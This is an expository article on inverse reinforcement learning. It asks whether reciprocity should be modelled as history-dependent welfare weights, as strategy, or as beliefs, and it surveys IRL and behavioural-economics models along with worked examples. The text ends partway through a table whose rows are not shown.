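# Modeling reciprocity and history-dependent values when inferring rewards from behavior

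## How rewards are inferred from behavior, and where a partner's history can enter

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what people want from what they do. The methods assume that people act to bring about what they value, so their choices are evidence of their values. Given a record of those choices, a program searches for a reward function that would make sense of them. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what happens at each step. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the idea in 2000. Economists were already estimating preferences from sequences of choices, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields have arrived at nearly the same mathematics. In the largest published application they know of, researchers at Google Maps used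 110 million trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

Much of what people value concerns other people, and to infer those values, IRL needs a way to express how much one person cares about another. Methods usually use a welfare weight, which is how much a person values a gain to someone else relative to a gain of their own. Most methods hold that weight fixed. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) infer such weights from play in games and explicitly assume that a person's level of altruism does not depend on whom the person is dealing with. They note that this assumption could be relaxed, but keep it for simplicity.

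People commonly help those who have helped them and refuse to help those who have not. This tendency, called reciprocity, is hard to explain with only a fixed weight on others' rewards. A person's regard for others may change with how the others behave, or it may stay the same while something else in the person's reasoning changes.

### From choices to rewards

The standard setting for IRL is a Markov decision process. At each step, the person is in a situation, or state, *s* and picks an action *a*. The action brings a reward *r(s,a)*, and the world moves to a new state *s′* with probability *p(s′|s,a)*. The person tries to maximize the total reward after discounting, which multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by *βᵗ*, where the discount factor *β* is between 0 and 1. If *β* is 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead is worth 7.29 now.

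A sensible choice therefore depends on more than the immediate reward. It depends on the long-run value of the action, which the literature writes as *Q*:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here *V(s′)* is the value of being in the new state and choosing well from then on. The probabilities *p* are the person's beliefs about what the action will lead to. Researchers often assume these beliefs are correct, but the formula doesn't require it.

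Someone who always maximized would always take the action with the highest *Q*. Real people waver, and two people in what looks like the same situation choose differently. IRL allows for this with the softmax rule, which gives every action some chance and better actions an exponentially greater one:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\sigma\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q(s,a')/\sigma\right)}$$

The left side is the probability that the person takes action *a* in state *s*, and *σ* sets the amount of noise. When *σ* is 0.5, an action whose *Q* is 1 higher than another's is about 7 times as likely to be chosen, and an action whose *Q* is 2 higher is about 55 times as likely. As *σ* approaches zero, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1, and as *σ* grows, the actions become closer to equally likely. Economists usually interpret the noise as considerations that the person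 can see and the observer cannot, while in IRL it more often represents a built-in preference for varied behavior. Rawat and Rust show that both interpretations give the same choice probabilities.

Inference works backward from a person's recorded choices to their reward function. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) sets out the Bayesian version. The program starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function. For each candidate, it computes how likely the recorded choices would be if the person had that reward function and followed the softmax rule, then updates the probabilities accordingly.

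Many reward functions can explain the same behavior equally well. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the reward of each action equals the logarithm of the frequency with which the person takes it. This reward function reproduces the person's behavior perfectly, whatever the behavior was, and it need not match what the person wanted. Beliefs add to the difficulty. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, imagines a shopper who takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. The shopper may want anchovies, or may want tuna and think that the can contains tuna. An observer has to assume some link from rewards to behavior before behavior can reveal rewards, and according to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), a preference for simple explanations is not in general enough to replace that assumption. This ambiguity matters because two reward functions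 that fit equally well in the original environment can predict different behavior in a new one, and predictions are usually wanted for new environments.

### Rewards with and without memory

Most IRL methods infer a Markovian reward, one that depends only on the current state and action. A history-dependent (or non-Markovian) reward also depends on earlier events. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward at step *t* as a function of everything the agent has observed and done up to and including that step.

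Topper and colleagues test their method on problems that include a simulated courier who must bring coffee to an office. Arriving at the office is rewarded only if the courier picked up coffee on the way, so a learner that records only locations and moves lacks the information that explains the behavior. Topper and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which memoryless IRL did poorly on tasks whose true reward depends on history, and agents trained on the inferred reward often earned no reward. Their method pairs each recorded choice with the sequence of events before it. It represents the reward with a reward machine, a small automaton that summarizes past events and sets the current reward based on that summary.

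What the state includes partly determines whether a reward counts as history-dependent. If the state includes "carrying coffee", the courier's reward is Markovian again. One can do the same for reciprocity by adding "this partner refused last time" to the state. But one must still decide whether the partner's refusal changes the reward or only changes what it is wise to do.

### Ana, Ben and Carl

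Suppose Ana can give up 1 unit of payoff to give a partner 3. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, use a game with these values. Ana has two partners. Ben has helped her in the past, and she helps him 9 times in 10. Carl has refused to help her, and she helps him 1 time in 10.

If both people in a pair face this choice in every round, they are playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When both help, each gains 2. When both refuse, each gets nothing. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 3. So in each round a player gets 1 more by refusing, whatever the other does, though both do better if both help than if both refuse. The continuation probability is the chance that the game goes on for another round. It matters because a player who expects more rounds has something to lose by refusing now. Glynatsi,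 Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, describe the simplest conditional strategies with two numbers, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated and the chance after the partner defected (that is, refused). Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is (1, 0). Ana's habits look like tit-for-tat with occasional lapses.

Her conduct so far is direct reciprocity because she responds to how each partner has treated her. If she had never met Carl but turned him away because she had heard that he refuses other people, that would be indirect reciprocity, a response to how someone has treated third parties. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* explains that indirect reciprocity relies on reputations and can give people a reason to cooperate even with those they are unlikely to meet again.

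A fixed-weight model, in which a person's welfare weight is the same whatever the partner has done, cannot reproduce Ana's behavior unless something else in the model distinguishes Ben from Carl. In a single round considered alone, helping lowers Ana's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, so with a weight of *w* she values helping either man at 3*w* − 1. If the data contain as many choices about Ben as about Carl, the best-fitting weight is one third. At that weight, the model predicts that Ana is indifferent and helps each man half the time, which doesn't match how she treats either of them.

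### Values, strategy and beliefs

With the noise *σ* at about 0.455, chosen to give round numbers, Ana helps Ben 9 times in 10 if helping him is worth 1 more to her than refusing, and she helps Carl 1 time in 10 if helping him is worth 1 less. Helping itself lowers her reward by 1 in either case, so something about Ben must add 2 to the value of helping him, and nothing similar can apply to Carl. The extra 2 might come from any of three places in a model of Ana.

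It might come from her **values**. Ana cares about Ben's gains two thirds as much as her own, and two thirds of 3 is 2. She cares about Carl's gains not at all. The weights differ because the men treated her differently, so this is a conditional-weight model, in which the welfare weight rises or falls with the partner's past conduct. The economist Joel Sobel calls the corresponding behavior intrinsic reciprocity. By the definition that Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, gives, someone with such preferences will sacrifice their own consumption to raise that of a person who has been kind, and will also sacrifice it to lower that of a person who has been unkind. Nothing need come back later. (Other authors call this strong reciprocity.)

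Her **strategy** could produce the same 2 without any regard for Ben. Suppose Ana cares only about her own payoffs, Ben helps 9 times in 10 after she helps and 1 time in 10 after she refuses, and the chance of another round is 5 in 6. Helping Ben now raises the chance that he helps in the next round, if there is one, by 0.8. His help is worth 3 to her, so the expected gain is 0.8 × 3 × 5/6 = 2. If Carl refuses whatever she does, helping him adds nothing. Sobel calls this instrumental reciprocity, which means returning kindness or harm because doing so brings benefits in later rounds. Ana's policy, her rule for choosing actions, depends on the history, but her reward function does not. *History Matters* (2026) points out more generally that a policy with access to the whole past lets agents reward and punish one another for earlier behavior, which a policy limited to the current state cannot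 always do.

An observer who missed the strategy would wrongly infer that Ana is fond of Ben. De Font-Reaulx describes the same mistake in a case without a partner. A woman gets a flu shot, and an IRL program infers that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when in fact she values not having the flu.

The remaining possibility is that Ana's **beliefs** do the work. In the model that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose, the agent adds to its own payoff the payoff of each other player, multiplied by its degree of belief that the player is a conditional cooperator of the same type:

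$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \neq i} R_j \, B_{ij}$$

*R* is a player's payoff, and *B* is agent *i*'s belief, between 0 and 1, that player *j* shares its utility function. The formula stays fixed, but the agent updates *B* by Bayes' rule as it watches people act. The simulated agents choose the best available action and occasionally slip at random, but the idea carries over easily enough to softmax. If Ana is two thirds sure that Ben is a cooperator of her own kind and nearly certain that Carl is not, the 2 appears again. On this account, Carl's refusals matter as evidence of what he is like, and their weight depends on the circumstances. Refusing someone who had just refused him would count against Carl much less, since a fellow reciprocator might have done the same.

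Beliefs are not fully separate from the other two. A strategic Ana also needs beliefs about how Ben will respond. *B* multiplies the other player's payoff, so it acts as a welfare weight, and an observer who saw only the weights could mistake the belief model for a conditional-weight model. The models differ in that the conditional weight changes with how Carl treated her, while the weight in the belief model changes with any evidence about his character.

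### What depends on the choice

All three accounts give the same probabilities for Ana's ordinary rounds with Ben and Carl, so more data of that kind will not distinguish them. Their predictions differ when her circumstances change, for example when she learns she is meeting Ben for the last time, or when she meets a stranger once with nobody watching. The table gives the chance that she helps in these cases, using the numbers above.

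| Where history sits | Ben, ordinary round | Carl, ordinary round | Ben, last meeting | Stranger, met once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 9 in 10 | Depends on her weight for strangers |
| Strategy | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Beliefs | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 9 in 10 | 3 in 4 |

The strategic Ana drops Ben as soon as he has nothing left to offer. The figure of 3 in 4 assumes that Ana starts out giving a stranger even odds of being a cooperator, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues do. On the values account, her dealings with Ben and Carl are not enough to predict how she will treat a stranger, because they do not reveal the weight she starts from.

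Experimenters have used the last meeting between partners to test why people reciprocate. In *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2011) call reciprocity intrinsic, or backward-looking, when a person judges the partner's record, and instrumental, or forward-looking, when the person cares about the partner's future response. Their subjects played a game of exchanging favors that ended at random, and in two of the four versions the experimenters announced the final period when it came. In that period, a subject who had been doing favors for later returns had no reason to do another.

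The choice of explanation also matters to anyone who has to act on it. Sobel imagines an executive, Paul, who loses his job after more than ten years and sabotages the company's files. Paul may be punishing his former boss, Marsha, to influence how people treat him in future. If so, he should be less likely to do it the older he is, and he needs people to know that he did it. Marsha would then do best to change what he stands to gain or lose after he leaves. If he is instead returning an injury for its own sake, his age should matter little, and whether Marsha had any alternative to firing him should matter a good deal. She would then look to how the company treats people while they still work there. Sobel is cautious about how far evidence can settle such disputes, since a determined advocate can usually make their preferred kind of story fit any single observation: "Rejecting a model is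 easy, rejecting an approach is nearly impossible." He thinks more precise versions of each story can be tested against data.

An AI assistant that learns from its user is in roughly Marsha's position. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines a problem in which a human and a robot are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start and has to infer. An assistant that deals with Ben, Carl and strangers on Ana's behalf will act on whatever it has inferred about her. Should the method that learns her values include her partners' past conduct in the reward function, or should it keep the reward free of history and explain her behavior by her strategy or beliefs?

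## Learning one fixed weight on other people's welfare

The simplest course is to leave partners' conduct out of the model altogether and use a fixed weight. Villin and Dimitrakakis work this approach out in detail. In their model, person *i* in a group of *n* people tries to maximize the total of this reward:

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

The first term, *rᵢ*, is the person's own gain, which Villin and Dimitrakakis call the intrinsic reward. The second is the others' average gain multiplied by the welfare weight *λᵢ*. Someone with a weight of 0 ignores the others. At 1, the others' average gain counts as much as the person's own, and at −1 it counts as an equal loss. If everyone in the group has a weight of −1, their rewards sum to zero and the game is purely competitive, like chess. If everyone has a weight of *n* − 1, they all maximize the sum of the group's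 intrinsic rewards, as a team would.

Villin and Dimitrakakis defend using one weight for all partners as a way to capture general tendencies, such as being helpful to people in general. They also assume that group members know each other's intrinsic rewards, which they consider reasonable for people who are familiar with one another. These two assumptions fit poorly together, because people who know each other well enough to know what each wants will usually also remember who helped and who didn't.

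Economists such as Charness and Rabin have used weighted sums of this kind to describe people, and engineers use them to build cooperative software agents. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) describes agents that add the others' average reward to their own, and agents that dislike being ahead of or behind the others. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) combines the two motives in one formula. An agent that dislikes inequality changes how it values a partner's gains as the game goes on, depending only on who is ahead. It treats a partner who got ahead by refusing to help the same as one who got ahead by luck.

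### What one group leaves open

Suppose an observer watches two chefs share a kitchen and wants to recover each chef's intrinsic reward and welfare weight. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that each chef follows the softmax rule, given how the other behaves. Even if the observer already knows the weights, one pair of chefs is not enough to determine the intrinsic rewards. Give every state *s* an arbitrary number *φ(s)*, and replace a chef's reward with

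$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

The chef now receives a bonus on entering a state and loses the same amount on leaving. In any given state, this changes the long-run value of every action by the same amount, so the chef behaves exactly as before. The same ambiguity exists when IRL is applied to a single person.

With several people, though, the probabilities *p* also depend on what the partners do. One partner steps aside when the chef walks toward the pot, and another blocks the way, so the same step leads to different places. A false bonus that cancels out with the first partner will usually show up in the chef's behavior with the second. Villin and Dimitrakakis give an exact condition for when two groups are different enough, which they call the rank condition after the rank of the matrix that expresses it. The observer has one unknown bonus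 for each state in each group, and the two groups together must rule out every combination of bonuses except a constant added everywhere.

This determines the intrinsic reward of a chef who cares only about themselves. If the chef also cares about the others, uncertainty about the others' rewards can leave the chef's own reward partly ambiguous, so the observer must watch each of them in two groups as well. For two-person games, it can be enough to watch three people in each of the three pairs they form.

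The main theorem covers the case where the observer doesn't know the weights either. Under the same conditions, the observer can recover every weight exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. If the observer's estimate of one chef's weight is too high, changing the estimate of that chef's own reward can't compensate, because the chef has one reward function but different partners, and the correction that works with one partner fails with another. Rescaling the partners' rewards also fails, because the partners act on those rewards in other groups, where the rescaled rewards wouldn't fit their behavior.

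The proof uses the same *λᵢ* in the equations for both groups. If Ana has one weight for Ben and another for Carl, each new partner adds an unknown as well as new evidence, and the theorem no longer applies. Some of her weights might still be recoverable, but showing this would require a different proof.

### Estimating the weight

An observer can rarely check the rank condition or choose who works with whom, so Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two Bayesian estimation methods that combine the data from whatever groups are available.

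The Direct Reward Posterior (DRP) extends ordinary Bayesian IRL to groups. It infers the weights along with the rewards, assuming everyone follows the softmax rule. It is slow because it must solve the whole game for each candidate set of rewards and weights.

The Policy-Oriented Reward Posterior (PORP) works in the other direction, first estimating how each player behaves without modeling why. It then scores each candidate reward by how close to optimal that behavior would be, with a penalty that grows with the gap from optimal. One version measures the gap as the most that any player could gain by switching to their best response. The other, called the policy stability gap, measures the distance between each player's behavior and the softmax response to the other players. The second is easier to compute because it needs only the values of actions under the behavior already estimated.

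Villin and Dimitrakakis tested both methods on randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. They simulated four people with random weights between −5 and 5, which gives four possible groups of three. Each method got 200 recordings of 1,000 steps. They compared their methods with two earlier ones, MAMQL and MAAIRL, which learn from a single group. In the table, random guessing would give an error of 1.

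| Method | Error in weights, four groups | Error in weights, one group | Computing time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORP, policy stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 | 384 |
| PORP, best-response gap | 0.392 | 1.431 | 684 |
| DRP | 0.040 | 0.059 | 6,200 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 | 312 |
| MAAIRL | – | 3.313 | 2,917 |

The times for PORP and DRP are for four groups. DRP did surprisingly well with one group here, but it was much less reliable in games with four players. Villin and Dimitrakakis report in the appendix that estimates of altruism depend more on the settings of the priors than estimates of intrinsic rewards do.

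Their second test used a kitchen based on *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook and deliver soup together. One simulated chef cared about cooking, one about delivering and one about both, and only two worked at a time. All three put a weight between −0.25 and 0 on each other's welfare, so they were indifferent or mildly hostile. After learning from 1,000 recordings, each method had to supply an AI partner for one of the chefs. The experimenters could set the partner's weight anywhere from −8 to 8.

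The PORP partner's behavior closely matched that of an ideal partner who knew the true rewards, even though PORP had seen no kind behavior. The error in the chef's welfare was 0.025 when PORP learned from all three pairs, 0.330 when it learned from one, and 0.450 with MAMQL. When the experimenters made the MAMQL partner more altruistic, the chef did no better and sometimes did worse, because the partner was putting more weight on a wrong estimate of what the chef wanted.

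These results are strong when the model is true. Each simulated person had one weight and followed the softmax rule, so the experiments don't test whether humans have such weights.

### Learning altruism from people

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied IRL to human players. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as white and 110 as Latino, to play a version of *Overcooked* with two separate kitchens. The left player had a short walk to the onions and the right player had a long one. The left player could put an onion on a "cooperation bridge" for the other, which left less time for making their own soups. Each participant believed they were playing with another person, but the partner was a bot that asked for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

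In the first of three one-minute rounds, Latino participants gave away 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and white participants gave 0.14. The standard deviations within the groups, 0.28 and 0.21 respectively, were larger than this difference. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variance in giving. Men gave more than women, and 78% of the white participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants. The difference between the cultural groups remained after controlling for gender. But the IRL program learned from each group's choices without this control, so some of the difference it learned may come from the groups' different proportions of men and women.

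The program used 2,958 short recordings from the first round, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. The onion went on the bridge in 476 of them. A neural network learned to assign a reward to each situation from 18 numbers describing it, such as the player's position and whether there was an onion on the bridge. On a scale where onions in one's own pot are worth 1, the other player's having an onion was worth 0.27 to the agent trained on Latino participants and 0.08 to the agent trained on white participants. These two values work much like a welfare weight for each group.

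The learned rewards carried over to new situations. In six new kitchen layouts, some making it easier to help and others harder, the agent trained on Latino participants always placed a higher relative value on sharing. Oliveira and colleagues then gave the agents a different task, in which an agent with a regular income could donate money to a poorer one. They matched the features by hand, so that "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource". The agent trained on Latino participants again gave more. No humans played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would have differed in the same way. Rajesh Rao, the senior author, suggests in an account from the University of Washington that a company could tune an AI system to a culture's values before deploying it in that culture.

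The first round left almost no room for reciprocity, because the bot was the one in need and had not yet done anything for the participant to repay or resent. In round 2, the participants moved to the harder kitchen, where a random half met a bot that gave them onions and the rest met one that never did. In round 3, they moved back to the easier side. Those who had received help now gave about twice as many onions per soup as in round 1 (*P* < 0.0001), while those who had received none gave about as many as before (*P* = 0.44).

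Since chance decided who got help, the help itself probably caused the increase, though not necessarily through gratitude. Participants may have copied what they saw or concluded that sharing was expected. Oliveira and colleagues compare the increase to the way people adjust their behavior to that of others. The lack of retaliation is also hard to interpret, because most people gave so little in round 1 that they had little room to give less.

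Whatever the reason, the IRL program could not have learned this effect, because its data covered only round 1 and none of its 18 numbers recorded whether anyone had helped the player before. A weight learned from round 1 would underpredict how much people who had received help gave in round 3. The study therefore shows that IRL can learn a group's average generosity toward a partner with no history, and its later rounds show that this generosity changes.

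### One weight for Ana

Ana's game fits the formula with a small adjustment. Villin and Dimitrakakis let each person's intrinsic reward depend only on the state and that person's own action, whereas Ben's gain of 3 comes from something Ana does. In their framework her action would change the state, and Ben would collect his reward there. Ignoring that short delay, helping is still worth 3*λ* − 1 more to Ana than refusing. With the noise *σ* at 0.5, which is a softmax sharpness of 2, the chance that she helps is

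$$P(\text{help}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(3\lambda - 1)}}$$

If Ana meets Ben and Carl equally often, the best single weight is again one third, which predicts 50% for everyone she meets. Fitting the two men separately gives about 0.70 for Ben and −0.03 for Carl. (The earlier weights of two thirds and zero assumed slightly less noise.) Carl's weight is close enough to zero that Ana need not wish him harm, and she just doesn't think his gain is worth what she would have to give up.

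A little data is enough to tell these fits apart. Suppose Ana meets each man ten times and helps Ben nine times and Carl once. Her choices are about 1,600 times as probable with the two separate weights as with the single one.

The single weight also depends on how often Ana meets each man. If three quarters of her recorded meetings are with Ben, she helps 70% of the time overall and the best weight rises to 0.47. If three quarters are with Carl, it falls to 0.19. Ana treats each man the same way in both records, but the first makes her look more than twice as altruistic as the second, so the weight is not a measure of her character alone.

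A more flexible program could go wrong in a less obvious way. Villin and Dimitrakakis infer everyone's intrinsic rewards along with the weights, so a program of this type might attribute Ana's different treatment of Ben and Carl to a difference in what the two men want. It could fit her choices perfectly by giving her a weight of 0.70 for everybody and inferring that help is worth 3 to Ben and −0.14 to Carl. Ana would then seem equally generous to everyone, withholding help from Carl only because he doesn't want it. Recordings of Carl gladly accepting help from other people would rule this out, but the program would then be left with a single weight that fits Ana's choices badly.

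### What a fixed weight does well

Fixed weights still have the advantage of requiring few parameters. For ten people, the model needs ten weights. A model with a separate weight for each person's regard for each other person needs 90, and most pairs may have met only once or twice. If Ana has met someone once and refused to help, the best-fitting separate weight for that person is minus infinity, and only a prior keeps the estimate sensible. Pooling her choices across partners avoids this but treats the partners as interchangeable. A conditional-weight model could also pool her choices by using one rule for how her weight responds to her partners' conduct, but the modeler has to choose the form of that rule.

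A fixed weight also gives a definite prediction of how a person will treat strangers, who have no past conduct to consult, as in the first round of the onion game. To use it, the observer doesn't have to know which partner is which, what each of them did before, or how much of it the person remembers. Many data sets lack that information.

A fixed weight can also capture a real difference between people. Psychologists have long asked people to divide money between themselves and an anonymous recipient who cannot respond, which leaves little room for strategy or for beliefs about what the other will do. People divide the money differently, and these differences help predict who donates and who cooperates in other settings. A person's regard for others may well have a stable part and a part that depends on how others treat them. Villin and Dimitrakakis leave the second part for later work,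 listing altruism that depends on the history of states and actions among the extensions they would like to see.

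## Utility functions that respond to kindness and harm

Economists have used conditional-weight models since the early 1990s, mostly to explain laboratory games in which people gave up money to reward or punish one another. Depending on the model, the weight responds to the harm a partner did, the options the partner passed up, the character the act reveals, or what the partner meant by it. The difference matters when inferring such a utility function from behavior, because a record of who did what includes only some of this information.

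### Kindness as intention

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, set out to model intrinsic reciprocity, including the fact that people reward and punish less as the cost of doing so rises. He measures how kind person *i* is to person *j* by comparing what *i* gives *j* with what *i* could have given:

$$f_i = \frac{x_j - x_j^{e}}{x_j^{\max} - x_j^{\min}}$$

Here *xⱼ* is the payoff that *i* expects *j* to get. The maximum and minimum are the best and worst that *i* could have done for *j*, given what *i* expects *j* to do. The "equitable" payoff *xⱼᵉ* lies halfway between the best and the worst once options that needlessly hurt someone are set aside. Person *i* then maximizes

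$$U_i = x_i + \tilde f_j\,(1 + f_i)$$

where the tilde marks *i*'s belief about how kind *j* is being. If that belief is positive, being kind in return adds to *i*'s utility. If it is negative, being unkind does.

In Ana's game, helping costs 1 unit and gives the partner 3, and each unit is worth *X*. If Ana expects Ben to help and thinks he expects the same of her, she expects to end up with 2*X*. His refusal would have left her with −*X*, so the equitable payoff is 0.5*X* and his kindness is 1.5/3, or 0.5. Helping him back makes her own kindness 0.5, while refusing makes it −0.5. Helping therefore adds 0.5 to her utility and costs her *X*, so she helps if *X* is below 0.5. If she and Carl each expect the other to refuse, both have a kindness of −0.5 and both refuse at any stakes. The same utility function can therefore account for both of Ana's relationships, which a fixed weight can't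 do.

Since helping adds 0.5 to Ana's utility and 3*X* to Ben's payoff, her welfare weight on Ben is 0.5/(3*X*). This weight is two thirds when *X* is 0.25 and one third when *X* is 0.5. Rabin intended the weight to fall as the stakes rise, and with large enough stakes his players behave almost as if they were selfish.

Ben's help is equally kind here whatever he expected Ana to do, because it is worth 3 to her either way. In other games, the kindness of an action can depend on what the person expected. Rabin's main example is a couple who want to spend the evening together, although one prefers opera and the other prefers boxing. If the boxing fan goes to the boxing and the opera lover thinks the fan expected to meet there, the opera lover takes no offense and goes too. If the opera lover thinks the fan expected the opera lover to be at the opera, the same choice looks like spite, since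 it spoils the evening for both. The opera lover then prefers to sit alone at the opera and spoil the fan's evening in return, if the stakes are low enough.

The fan's action and the material payoffs are the same in both cases, but the opera lover's preference reverses because of a belief about the fan's belief. Rabin concludes that no reassignment of payoffs to the physical actions can reproduce both choices. A Markovian reward on physical states therefore can't express his model, and a history-dependent reward can do so only if the history determines what each person thought the other expected.

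An action also shows intention only if the person had a choice. Rabin writes that "you are not grateful to somebody who is simply doing what he must," and his formula assigns a kindness of zero to cooperation in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where the partner can only cooperate.

### Kindness as character

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, objected that models like Rabin's are complicated and need some notion of what is fair in every game. He supposed that people care less about whether a partner plays fairly than about whether the partner is a nice person. Each person *i* has an altruism level *aᵢ* between −1 and 1, and puts this weight on person *j*'s payoff:

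$$w_{ij} = \frac{a_i + \mu\,a_j}{1 + \mu}$$

The number *μ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the partner's altruism, *aⱼ*, matters. People can't see *aⱼ* directly, so they infer it from the partner's behavior using Bayes' rule. When *μ* is 0, the model reduces to a fixed weight for each person.

Levine used the ultimatum game to show that fixed weights on other people's payoffs cannot explain how people behave. A proposer demands part of a sum, and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In the last of ten rounds of an experiment run in four countries, with the sum scaled to $10, about half the proposers demanded around $6 and a fifth demanded $7 or so. Responders rejected 35% of the larger demands. To produce that many rejections, the middle group of people must be indifferent between accepting $3 and denying the proposer $7, which requires a weight of −3/7 on the proposer's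 payoff. But people that spiteful would not make modest demands as proposers. Levine calculated that demanding $7 would be worth 3.71 to them and demanding $6 only 3.43, yet in the data this group demands $6. The contradiction disappears if weights depend on the other person's character, because a greedy demand marks the proposer as spiteful and even a mild responder turns against a spiteful person.

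His preferred estimates set *μ* at 0.45 and divide people into three groups, with altruism of −0.90 (20% of people), −0.22 (52%) and 0.29 (28%). If Ana and Ben belong to the most altruistic group and Carl to the most spiteful, Ana puts a weight of 0.29 on Ben and −0.08 on Carl. Helping Ben is then worth 3 × 0.29 − 1 = −0.13 to her, so even the most altruistic people in this population would rather not help each other at these payoffs.

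Levine applied his estimates to a different game, in which two players take turns either taking most of a growing pot or passing. He used the last move of that game to set the 0.29, which left nothing to adjust for the earlier moves. Under his model, players' departures from their best choices in those moves cost them about 1.5 cents a game on average, compared with 14.5 cents under the assumption that they were selfish. The sizes of the estimated weights are still hard to believe. They imply that 72% of people would pay something to make an average stranger poorer, while the larger study described below finds a positive weight in nearly nine people out of ten. The argument against fixed weights doesn't depend on these sizes, though.

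Levine's model requires beliefs only about what the partner is like. He stresses that the result is an ordinary game with private information. An observer could include Ana's current estimate of Carl's altruism in the state and write the reward as a function of that estimate, much as in the belief model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues.

### Misconduct as a switch

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin (2002) proposed something simpler still, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*. A person divides their concern between the two payoffs, and the other's part shrinks by a set amount if the other has misbehaved:

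$$U = (1-w)\,x_{\text{own}} + w\,x_{\text{other}}, \qquad w = \begin{cases}\beta & \text{when ahead}\\ \alpha & \text{when behind}\end{cases} \;-\; \theta \ \text{ after misconduct}$$

On this scale the two weights add up to 1. Dividing *w* by 1 − *w* gives the welfare weight used so far, which is also the most the person would pay to give the other 1. Ana's welfare weight of two thirds on Ben corresponds to a *w* of 0.4, since 0.4/0.6 is two thirds. If she is ahead of both men, *θ* has to be 0.4 for Carl to count for nothing. With a *θ* of 0.1, his *w* would be 0.3 and his welfare weight 0.43, and she would still prefer to help him.

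The modeler has to supply a rule for what counts as misconduct. Beyond that rule, the model requires only a record of acts, which the modeler can compress to a single fact about each partner. This is the easiest of these models to turn into a history-dependent reward.

### Players who move in turn

Rabin's model covers two people who act at the same moment. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A Theory of Sequential Reciprocity*, let people revise their view of each other's intentions after every move. They measure kindness *k* in units of payoff, as the difference between what one person means the other to have and the midpoint of what they could have given:

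$$U_i = x_i + Y_i\,k_i\,\tilde k_j$$

*Yᵢ* is how much reciprocity matters to person *i*. Suppose Ben moves first and helps Ana, and she believes he expected her to help him back. He then meant her to end with 2, whereas refusing would have left both with nothing. The midpoint of those two payoffs is 1, and his kindness is the amount by which 2 exceeds it, which is also 1. Helping him back adds 3 to his payoff and 3*Y* to her utility, so her welfare weight on him is *Y*. A *Y* of two thirds reproduces the weight from the values account. If she instead believes he expected nothing in return, he meant her to have 3, so his kindness is 1.5. At that *Y*, her weight on him rises to 1, even though Ben's action is the same.

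Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher (2006), in *A Theory of Reciprocity*, combined intentions with a dislike of inequality. In their model, the unkindness of an offer is the gap between the two payoffs multiplied by a factor, which is 1 if the proposer could reasonably have offered more and smaller if not. If a proposer keeps 8 out of 10 and expects the responder to accept, the gap is 6. Rejecting costs the responder 2 and takes 8 from the proposer, so a responder whose concern for reciprocity is *ρ* rejects when 6 × 8 × *ρ* exceeds 2, or when *ρ* is above about 0.04. If the proposer had no choice and the factor is 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.14 and fewer people reject.

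| Model | What moves the weight | What an observer needs besides the acts |
|---|---|---|
| Charness and Rabin | Misconduct | A rule for what counts as misconduct |
| Levine | The partner's inferred altruism | The person's belief about the partner's character |
| Rabin | Intended kindness | The partner's options, and beliefs about beliefs |
| Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger | Intended kindness, revised at each move | The partner's options, and beliefs about beliefs |
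| Falk and Fischbacher | The payoff gap, scaled by how much choice the partner had | The partner's options, and beliefs about beliefs |

### The same offer with different alternatives

If intentions matter, people should react differently to the same payoffs depending on what else their partner could have chosen. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) tested this in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* with four miniature ultimatum games. In every game the proposer could offer to keep 8 and give the responder 2, and only the alternative to that offer differed between games.

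| The proposer's alternative | Responders who rejected 8 for the proposer and 2 for themselves |
|---|---|
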